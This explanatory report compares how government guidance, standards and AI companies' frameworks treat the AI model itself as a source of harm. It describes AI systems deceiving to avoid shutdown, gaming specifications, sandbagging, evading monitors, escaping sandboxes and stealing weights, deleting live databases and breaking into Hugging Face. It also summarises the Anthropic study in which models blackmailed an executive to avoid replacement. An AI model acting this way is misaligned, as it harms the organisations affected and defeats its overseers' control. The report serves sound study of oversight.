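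The press release also describes control incidents differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". This wording includes the hijacked agents that the footnote excludes, since they too act outside the user's intent. It leaves out an agent that disables its monitor inside a sealed test, where there may be no real-world impact. The NSA gives three examples of harm: network activity that bypasses restrictions, the removal of sensitive data, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A hijacked agent could do all three. Readers who know only the press release will probably miss the distinction that the formal definition was written to make.

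A different complaint concerns the organisations that agents break into. Parnes (2026) asks "What about the victims?" in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion piece whose summary line describes them as "dangerously exposed". The agencies want developers to have a channel for incoming reports and to coordinate with affected parties, but victims have to wait for developers to do so.

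The complaint has some merit because the definition depends on whether anyone directed the agent. A company that finds an agent in its network can see the intrusion, but it cannot tell whether someone directed it, because whoever ran the agent has the instructions and the record of its work. The company can treat the event as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, lock the agent out and repair the damage. But it needs evidence that only the operator holds to judge whether the agent will try again or has left copies of the data elsewhere.

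### NIST's control overlays

The respondents who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks often asked for overlays. An overlay takes controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system, so a security team doesn't have to work through the whole catalogue. NIST had proposed a series of overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

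The overlay proposal does not adopt the threat source used in the *Key Practices*, a misbehaving model. It came fourteen months before the agencies defined "uninstructed", and it presented the overlays as a way to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That aim could cover harm from such a model but does not mention one. The parent catalogue uses the statutory definition of an incident, which is based on what happens to the target. The *Key Practices* do not supply a link to the catalogue either, because the reference codes beside their recommendations come from the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, published in November, still deals with adversaries.

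NIST could close the gap by adding a few sentences of explanation to an overlay for agents. SP 800-53 already contains a control for least privilege, which an overlay can recommend either because someone may hijack the agent or because the agent may overstep without any attacker. A company would probably begin by removing the same permissions in both cases, but it would then run different tests. To check its defences against hijacking, it would feed the agent malicious text. To check whether the agent takes actions nobody instructed, it would give the agent a harmless task with an obstacle, such as a credential that doesn't work, and watch what the agent did next.

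## What do British, Five Eyes, European and Singaporean documents say about the model as a source of harm?

CISA and the NSA wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with cyber agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, five months before CISA and the NSA helped define the SI control incident. The agencies warn that an agent may deceive people to avoid shutdown, but they use the term "rogue agent" only for agents that an attacker has compromised.

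### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool can then approve payments through the agent. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made every payment.

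Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting up the system, such as checking an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, where one agent's hallucination can become another's input. Accountability risks arise when an outcome is hard to explain afterwards. If several agents share payment approvals and each keeps its own partial log, investigators may never learn which one went wrong.

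Behaviour risks cover the ways in which agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". Only the last implies an attacker, but the category's opening scenario involves a malicious insider, who asks an agent that installs software updates to also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. OWASP's entry on excessive agency has the same weakness, because its definition is broad but its worked example is an attack.

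After the scenario, the agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming. Nobody told the agent to disable the updates and no attacker is involved, so the example is at level 4 on the threat-source scale. The example suits security teams because the agent weakens the system's defences while meeting its target.

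A passage on deception reaches level 5. The agencies say some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", which means giving false information or hiding their true capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it found instead of reporting it. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how they behave in deployment.

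The guidance ends with more general advice that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The quoted phrase is at level 3, because it covers hijacked, faulty and misaligned agents alike. This vagueness is useful because a company can plan for backups and containment without predicting the cause of a failure. But the examples of the uptime agent and the deceptive agent show that the agencies meant to include harm without an attacker, and the guidance as a whole is at level 5.

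A security team could still miss this if it searched the document for familiar terms. The entry on rogue agents, under structural risks, describes "a single compromised agent" that spreads false information and exploits the trust of other agents. Its listed causes include stolen credentials and supply chain tampering, which puts it at level 2. OWASP's agentic Top 10, which is on the agencies' reading list, has a broader entry that also covers agents that go wrong by themselves. The agencies' reference to insider threats is just as narrow as their rogue agent entry, because it concerns an attacker who exploits a compromised agent's legitimate access.

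### Controls for an agent that misbehaves unprompted

Several of the controls the agencies recommend address the model's own behaviour. To detect specification gaming, they recommend adversarial testing and reward modelling that includes security constraints alongside performance goals. Reward modelling trains a system to score an agent's behaviour, so the uptime agent would be penalised for a missed update as well as rewarded for every hour without a reboot. The agencies also advise operators to watch for goal drift by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved list before it acts.

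Other controls make sense mainly if an agent's reports about itself may be false. The agencies want monitoring that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and several independent monitors that check its reports against system logs. Agents should run where they cannot write to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. This review would have stopped the update agent in the insider scenario, and would also stop an agent trying to hide its own mistake. Organisations should regularly test whether an agent can get past its monitors, its guardrails and the people who approve its actions.

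The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by rating a deletion as routine.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following it would have kept the agents at Replit and PocketOS away from live databases, regardless of why they deleted the data. But many organisations were already using agents for riskier work. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

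The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for danger in the interactions between a system's parts, including its human operators, rather than in one faulty component. They want security teams to use it to deal with "safety and security concerns concurrently". This is a considerable change from 2023, when the British, American and Australian agencies put safety testing outside the scope of their guidelines on secure AI development.

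Their advice on ordinary threat modelling has changed less. They refer organisations to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP for lists of risks, and caution that existing frameworks may not fully capture "some attack vectors unique to agentic AI". This caution covers attacks missing from the frameworks, but not the lack of an entry for the uptime agent.

### Britain's interim advice of August 2026

Britain's NCSC returned to the subject that summer. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* quotes a 4 August statement by the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about "unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". Whitehouse did not name a case, but a week earlier AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had detected unusual data transfers during one of its cyber tests. Its investigators found that agents had taken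 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that NCSC published practical advice in a blog post on 20 August, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The May guidance had told organisations to keep agents to low-risk work. The August advice is mainly for organisations that intend to give agents considerable autonomy, and it focuses on how to contain those agents.

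*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) points out that NCSC gave recent incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" as its reason for writing the advice. "Unintended" could describe any malfunction and by itself would put the advice at level 3. But "unsanctioned" means that nobody gave permission, and NCSC used it about incidents in which the AI systems themselves carried out the activity, so the advice is at level 4.

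NCSC explains such behaviour by saying that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may interpret its goals literally, in a passage quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The passage describes specification gaming without using the term. Turner's detailed account of the advice doesn't mention deception, although Whitehouse had raised it two weeks before.

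NCSC also describes how an agent can do harm without an attacker or a wrong aim. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the surrounding software may compress older text to make room, and a rule such as "never delete live data" can be lost. NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but tells organisations not to rely on instructions alone.

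Its main technical control is the sandbox, and it grades network restrictions on a four-level scale unrelated to the threat-source scale. At the first level, an agent can reach the whole internet; at the second, only approved destinations; at the third, only the service that runs its model; and at the fourth, nothing outside the sandbox, which must then contain the model too. A similar scale for computing hardware runs from machines shared with other work to dedicated equipment.

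Heaton argues that network limits matter even for an agent that can only read. Such an agent can leak private data by including it in the next web address it visits, and fetching a page can confirm a request or start a password reset. OWASP recommends read-only access as a remedy for several kinds of excessive agency, but this restriction does not prevent either problem.

An approved list might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but only if it had left out the hosting company, and an agent repairing a test system on the same host would probably have needed that connection. NCSC's advice on credentials would have been better protection: each agent gets its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and passwords or tokens that expire as soon as practicable. A proxy, an intermediary program, can also add the credential to a request so that the agent never receives it.

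NCSC warned that agents can find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of each. Turner reports other advice that would help against an agent that resists control, though NCSC may not have had such an agent in mind. Logs should be unalterable where possible. Operators should be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may involve stopping the program and cutting the agent's access to the network and the model. Organisations new to autonomous agents may want to run them only in office hours at first, and allow night and weekend work only after the controls have proved effective.

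NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to attribute, for instance by adding identifying details to outgoing messages. A company that found an unknown agent in its network could then contact whoever ran it. This would partly address the complaint that the US practices of October neglect victims.

### From the UK code to a European standard

NCSC also recommends a formal standard, EN 304 223, for agents. In its summary of the Five Eyes guidance, which New Business carried, it describes the standard as a baseline for AI systems in general, "including agentic systems". The standard began as British policy, and its account of threats predates its publication.

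The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It justified a separate code for AI by listing data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and "operational differences associated with data management". Data poisoning is at level 1, and indirect prompt injection can reach level 2. The technology ministry, DSIT (2025), developed the code with NCSC, planned to submit it to the European standards body ETSI, and promised to update the British text to match whatever ETSI adopted.

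ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that it has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones, across five phases from design to disposal. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, a day before OWASP released its list for agents.

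Moving from a specification to a European Standard mainly changed the document's status. National standards organisations reviewed the text and approved it by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. They then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI also has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms to the standard.

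ETSI kept the threats the British government set out in January and gives the same four reasons for a separate AI standard, in almost the same words. It also keeps 13 principles in five phases. It defines adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model inversion (working out private training data from a model's outputs), but not agents or misalignment. Its reading list cites the first edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although in March NIST had issued a new edition with a section on agents.

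None of the 13 principles is about harm that begins with the model. The third covers threats and risks "to the AI system" rather than from it. The twelfth, on monitoring the system's behaviour, comes closest. It requires operators to examine their logs for unexpected behaviour, and ETSI gives data drift and poisoning as examples of causes. That is level 3, much like the international guidelines of 2023. A principle on human responsibility could also help when a model deletes something unprompted, but ETSI did not connect the principle to such a case.

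EN 304 223 is therefore a poor match for the use NCSC recommends. A company could build an agent that meets the standard without ever testing what the agent does when a password fails. NCSC's advice of May and August covers that risk better, but it was published in blog posts, so a buyer cannot ask for a certificate of conformity with it.

### The EU code and the model as an insider

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, includes the model as a source of harm in its security rules. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, those that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

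The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. On their own, this description and list would have kept the older division between safety and security.

The security measures address threats from both people and models. Signatories undertake to guard against insider threats, and the experts include exfiltration and sabotage by models among these. The measures therefore include background checks on staff and training in recognising disloyal colleagues, as well as sandboxes meant to keep a model from copying itself out. Developers also have to check training data for signs of tampering, which could be the work of an employee or of a model that helps prepare the data.

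Conventional threat models treat a model's weights as an asset that someone other than the model might steal. The EU code also allows for the possibility that the model itself escapes with its weights. The developer could then no longer correct the model, so the provision is at level 5.

The EU code was early in treating the model as a source of harm. OWASP had listed misaligned and deceptive behaviour five months before, but in a document with no legal force. NIST's centre asked about uncompromised models six months after the EU code, and the US definition of a control incident came nine months after that.

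The code's wording matters more because the AI Act legally requires developers of these models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A regulator could reasonably ask a signatory what prevents its model from stealing itself, and an answer that covered only hackers and employees would be incomplete.

The insider provision is also narrow because it protects only the developer's models, and few companies develop models of this kind. An agent that erased a rental firm's customer records would not have stolen or sabotaged a model, and the firm would have no duties under the chapter.

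### Singapore's two agencies

Singapore divided the subject between a security agency and a technology regulator. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, covering both conventional attacks on AI and adversarial machine learning. They influenced the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which lists them alongside ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's Top 10. A year later, CSA opened a consultation on an addendum for agents, in which it advised system owners to map an agent's workflow and choose controls for the risks at each step.

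Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a governance framework for agents in January 2026. The risks it lists include erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date, and unauthorised actions, in which an agent exceeds its permitted scope, for example by skipping an approval that company policy requires. IMDA sorts these risks by what the agent does, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction, so the framework is at level 3. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance, making named people accountable, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

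This arrangement, like the old split between safety and security, put attacks in the security agency's guidelines and an agent's own errors in a governance document. A Singaporean security team that read only CSA's 2024 guidelines would have found little about those errors.

The table gives the highest level that each document reaches.

| Document | Wording on the model's own acts | Level | Main controls | Legal force |
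|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA guidelines, October 2024 | Attacks on AI systems | 2 | Security measures for each stage of a system's life | Voluntary |
| UK code, January 2025, and ETSI's TS 104 223 and EN 304 223, April and December 2025 | Unexpected behaviour, with data drift and poisoning as examples | 3 | Threat modelling, testing, monitoring of logs | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them |
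| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Loss of control; exfiltration and sabotage by models as insider threats | 5 | Sandboxes, staff checks, checks on training data | Optional to sign; signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| IMDA framework, January 2026 | Erroneous and unauthorised actions | 3 | Limits on tools and access, human accountability, testing, monitoring | Voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Specification gaming; "strategic deception" | 5 | Low-risk tasks only, independent monitors, logs the agent cannot alter | Voluntary |
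| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | "Unsanctioned or unintended activity" | 4 | Layered sandboxes, separate identities, immediate shutdown | Voluntary, until formal guidance replaces it |

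## How have AI companies' own frameworks treated their models?

AI companies publish security guides for people who build software with AI, and separate frontier safety frameworks for their own most capable models. A security guide describes threats and defences, like OWASP's lists. In a frontier framework, a company commits to testing new models for dangerous abilities, and to adding protection or holding a model back if it reaches a set threshold. Google DeepMind added deception by models to its framework in February 2025, three months before Google's security engineers published a paper on "rogue actions" by agents. This timing is only weak evidence that the framework influenced the paper, because the engineers described a different and milder danger. Clear signs of borrowing between security and frontier safety appear only in 2026.

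### Rogue actions at Google

In 2023 Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which it presents as a response to security professionals' concerns. One of the framework's six elements is to bring AI into an organisation's "threat universe". That phrase could cover AI as an attacker as well as a target, but the examples of AI vulnerabilities in Google's 2025 paper explaining the framework were data poisoning, model evasion (inputs crafted to mislead a model) and prompt injection. All three begin with an attacker, so they belong at levels 1 and 2 of the threat-source scale.

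*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as two key risks. It describes rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating actions" (quoted in Willison). This description doesn't specify a cause. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for companies, defines a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent" and includes hallucination by the model as one accidental cause.

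Rogue actions are therefore at level 3. The main security documents each use "rogue" differently. In the Five Eyes guidance, a rogue agent is one that an attacker has compromised. In OWASP's agentic list, it may be compromised or misaligned, and for Google, it may simply be confused.

Google's two definitions of a rogue action also differ from each other. If an assistant skips a required approval because its user is in a hurry, it breaks company policy but does what the user wanted. That is a rogue action under the paper's definition but not under the questionnaire's.

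Google's questionnaire asks whether the agent's tools have guardrails against "accidental or malicious misuse" of data and systems. Because this includes accidents, the guardrails count as a control for damage without an attacker. The question on testing asks only how the agent handles prompt injection.

Prompt injection is also prominent in Google's *Focus on Agents*, which extends SAIF's map of risks. Google says the main security challenge when an agent takes in information is distinguishing trusted commands from everything else the agent reads. Díaz and colleagues do recognise a more general problem, which Willison quotes: the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also increase the risk.

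### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a catalogue of the ways agents fail in April 2025. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of Microsoft's 2019 list and of the work that became MITRE ATLAS. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would result. The method also covers failures that no attacker causes.

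Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* keeps the 2019 division between safety and security failures, and also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones. According to Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*, a summary on a news aggregator, the new failures include agent compromise, injection and impersonation, and manipulation of the workflows between agents. The older ones include memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside content. Each of these normally involves an attacker.

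The red team revised the catalogue in June 2026 after a year of red teaming, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). It added seven failure modes. Feedbagel singles out two of them, supply chain compromise and goal hijacking, both of which are again attacks. The emphasis may partly reflect the method, because red teaming mostly finds things attackers can do. Real attacks on agents had also surged in the meantime.

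Misaligned behaviour could fit under safety failures in Microsoft's scheme, which is where the 2019 list put reward hacking. The security failures named in the summary are at level 2.

### How deception entered the frontier frameworks

Google DeepMind was the third leading developer to adopt a frontier framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Its framework is organised around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. The original version, of 17 May 2024, had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. A model could use autonomy for a criminal's purposes or for its own, so the autonomy heading does not specify whether the harm starts with a person or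 with the model.

The next version is dated 4 February 2025, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists two sources of risk in it, misuse and deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want while they are watching, but has different aims. Google DeepMind planned deployment procedures against misuse, and detection and monitoring against deceptive alignment. The second version therefore reaches level 5 and also prescribes a control for harm that starts with the model.

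Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, widened the category of "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment risk". The new term is broader because a model can pursue the wrong aim openly. The framework also covers misuse and machine-learning research, and it sets capability levels and a mitigation approach for each of the three areas.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, according to a company post updated for the release (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the new version also merges the risks from misalignment and machine-learning research. One possible reason is that a model working on AI research is well placed to act on a wrong aim, because it can affect the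 training of other models. The analysis welcomes the new levels, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI published its framework earlier but took longer to discuss misalignment at any length. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the original to 18 December 2023. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the original for containing a single "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment.

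The April 2025 revision was more specific. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces "research categories", which include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication. These are level 5 dangers, but OpenAI placed them outside its three "tracked" categories of biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The framework's main duties applied only to tracked capabilities. OpenAI had to have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reached the High level in one of them, and during development as well if the model reached Critical.

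OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It judged that the research categories did not yet meet these criteria, and it was still developing threat models and tests for them. Sandbagging is hard to measure because a model that successfully hides an ability will appear not to have it. A company with such a rule may therefore take longer to set a threshold for this danger if its models are better at concealment.

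The commentary on the revision was more favourable about how prominently OpenAI now discussed misalignment in models its own staff used, but it called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework committed the company to little.

### Loss of control as a legal category

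OpenAI later wrote another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It serves as both the safety framework required by California's law on frontier AI and the public summary required by the EU's code of practice. It includes loss of control, a risk category that was missing from the tracked list of April 2025. OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows the EU code's, and its list of causes also includes misalignment and deception.

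OpenAI grades the risk in three tiers. A Tier 1 model can finish complicated tasks but works below the level of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading human control.

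If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. This commitment covers loss of control, whereas OpenAI made no such commitment for sandbagging in April 2025. However, OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. The framework applies to released models, but only "in some cases" to those OpenAI uses internally.

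The frameworks also address much larger harms than a security guide does. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The loss of a rental company's database would fall far below that threshold, which is reasonable for a policy on catastrophes but leaves such cases to the security team.

This framework still separates safety from security. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that broke into a stranger's server could fall under both. In its security chapter, OpenAI commits to protecting model weights and customer data with layers of controls against "network, device, and personnel risks". That description fits hackers and employees better than a model, although signatories to the EU code are asked to count the model among possible insiders.

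### Why a capability threshold can fail

The tiers measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies, treats such thresholds as a standard component of these policies. One of Anthropic's definitions concerns "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the newsletter *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders it might meet this definition imminently. A perfectly obedient model could accelerate progress in this way, so meeting the definition would not show that the model was misaligned.

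One advantage of measuring ability is that a company has to prove only that its model could evade a monitor, not that it would. Banks use the same reasoning when they require two people to open a vault, without accusing either of planning a theft.

But a model of modest ability can still do harm that nobody asked for, and the company may measure its ability incorrectly. OpenAI tries to allow for measurement error by treating a test result as the least a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Even that caution may not be enough at Tier 3, because if monitors cannot reliably detect evasion, finding none is poor evidence that none occurred.

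A mistake of this sort happened in July 2026, apparently without any sandbagging. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

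Outsiders asked whether OpenAI had also missed one of its own thresholds. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that, according to experts, the models involved may have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's policies required stronger action. OpenAI did not classify them that way. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named a different model, Astra, as the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied its 2025 framework and reasoned that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

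The dispute is hard to resolve from outside because OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. The break-in also shows a limitation in the 2025 framework, because it happened during testing and the framework required safeguards for a model at the High level only before deployment. A model just below Critical could therefore escape from a laboratory before most of the framework's requirements applied.

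### OpenAI's new position

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes a third from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a journalist that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The existing framework had a threshold for a model's hacking skills but no equivalent threshold for the possibility that a model would use those skills unprompted.

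New monitoring became compulsory whenever OpenAI used reinforcement learning on models at or above a certain level of ability. According to Constantin, this monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power. But OpenAI still decided which training runs to monitor by judging how capable the models were, so a model it underestimated could again go unmonitored.

In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would have to make this argument without waiting for a test to reveal a dangerous ability. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on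 a framework to codify it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, sets out the company's current practice. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review, which also covers its safeguards, before moving to the next stage.

OpenAI combines four kinds of protection, in a balance that changes from stage to stage: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Research models may not have finished their safety training, and they can take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI therefore treats the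 model as a possible source of harm from the start, before customers or attackers can reach it.

A model deployed internally at OpenAI has much the same access as an employee, including to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests whether it tries to get around safety or security restrictions. After deployment, the company monitors particularly for attempts to send confidential information outside.

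Once a model is deployed externally, people who want to misuse it also become a threat. OpenAI's investigators use a single process to look for both misuse, such as users planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and misalignment, where the model itself has misbehaved. The broad category that NIST staff proposed in May 2026 similarly grouped the two, but OpenAI has different protections for each.

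Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. When an agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement for a long training run, but it would still have been too slow to stop the PocketOS deletion.

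The table compares the documents from both families, by the highest level their wording reaches.

| Document | Harm that starts with the model | Level | What the company does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's guidance on agents, from May 2025 | Rogue actions, whatever the cause | 3 | Recommends guardrails in tools |
| Security failures in Microsoft's taxonomy, April 2025 and June 2026 | None among the main examples, which are attacks | 2 | Recommends defences against attacks |
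| Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025 | Deceptive alignment, later misalignment | 5 | Sets capability levels and mitigations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Sandbagging, undermining safeguards | 5 | Studies them, without a threshold for either |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control | 5 | Withholds a model if the remaining risk is too high |
| OpenAI's practices, November 2026 | Misalignment at every stage | 5 | Isolates, monitors and reviews models |

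### Did the language cross over?

The AI companies' frontier frameworks named the model as a source of harm slightly earlier than their security guides did. But OWASP published its entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour in the same month that Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework, so security specialists outside the companies were already discussing the idea.

The wording of Google's security guide does not suggest that the company's frontier framework influenced it, though such influence would be most likely at Google, which wrote both. Google DeepMind was concerned with a model that hides its aims, while Díaz and colleagues described unwanted actions of any origin, a category closer to OWASP's excessive agency. If the security engineers had taken their category from the frontier framework, they would probably have given deception a more central place.

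The best-documented borrowing was by an AI company from cybersecurity. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling agents that might not behave as intended. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the roadmap drew on cybersecurity by treating these agents as potential insider threats. Frontier researchers were already worried about misalignment, and they took from security a way to plan for it.

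OpenAI has explicitly used misalignment as an argument for changing security rules, a connection that the order of publication alone could not establish. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of OpenAI policy proposals, cites the Hugging Face break-in and "other misaligned model activity" as reasons for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. It notes that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

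OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. That requirement would cover many more parties than the few laboratories that write frontier frameworks.

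## Did experiments and incidents drive the revisions?

OWASP listed misaligned and deceptive behaviour as a threat in February 2025. The best-known experiment on such behaviour came out four months later, and an agent's deletion of a live database first made headlines a month after that. Neither could have prompted OWASP's entry, although laboratory work in late 2024 on deceptive models could have. Later revisions are harder to judge, because a document published after an incident may have been started long before it.

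### Models as insider threats

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested how models behave inside a company when their position or goals are threatened. The researchers had 16 models from several developers act as agents with harmless business goals, handling a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive will replace it that afternoon and is having an affair.

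Many of the agents threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. The Jerusalem Post reports that the highest rate of misconduct was 96 per cent, for blackmail by Claude Opus 4. In another scenario, agents leaked confidential documents to a competitor. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which the researchers report that models from every major provider they tested showed some willingness to do such harm. The researchers compared the models to a trusted employee who suddenly starts working against the company.

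The researchers removed the pressure to check whether it had caused the misconduct. When the company still supported the agent's goal and nobody planned to replace the agent, no model leaked documents. Three models still blackmailed the executive, though much less often.

Critics called the scenarios contrived. A real mailbox seldom contains both a shutdown plan and the means of preventing it. In the scenarios, the agent could do little except accept its replacement or cause harm. Some models also suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

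The researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and said they knew of no such case in real use. They defended the study as a stress test, meant to find failures before companies gave agents more power. That is a good defence of the method, but a scenario built to produce blackmail can show only that blackmail is possible. A security team can therefore learn very little about its own agents from the 96 per cent figure.

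Anthropic now blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself, and says its newer models no longer behave this way (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

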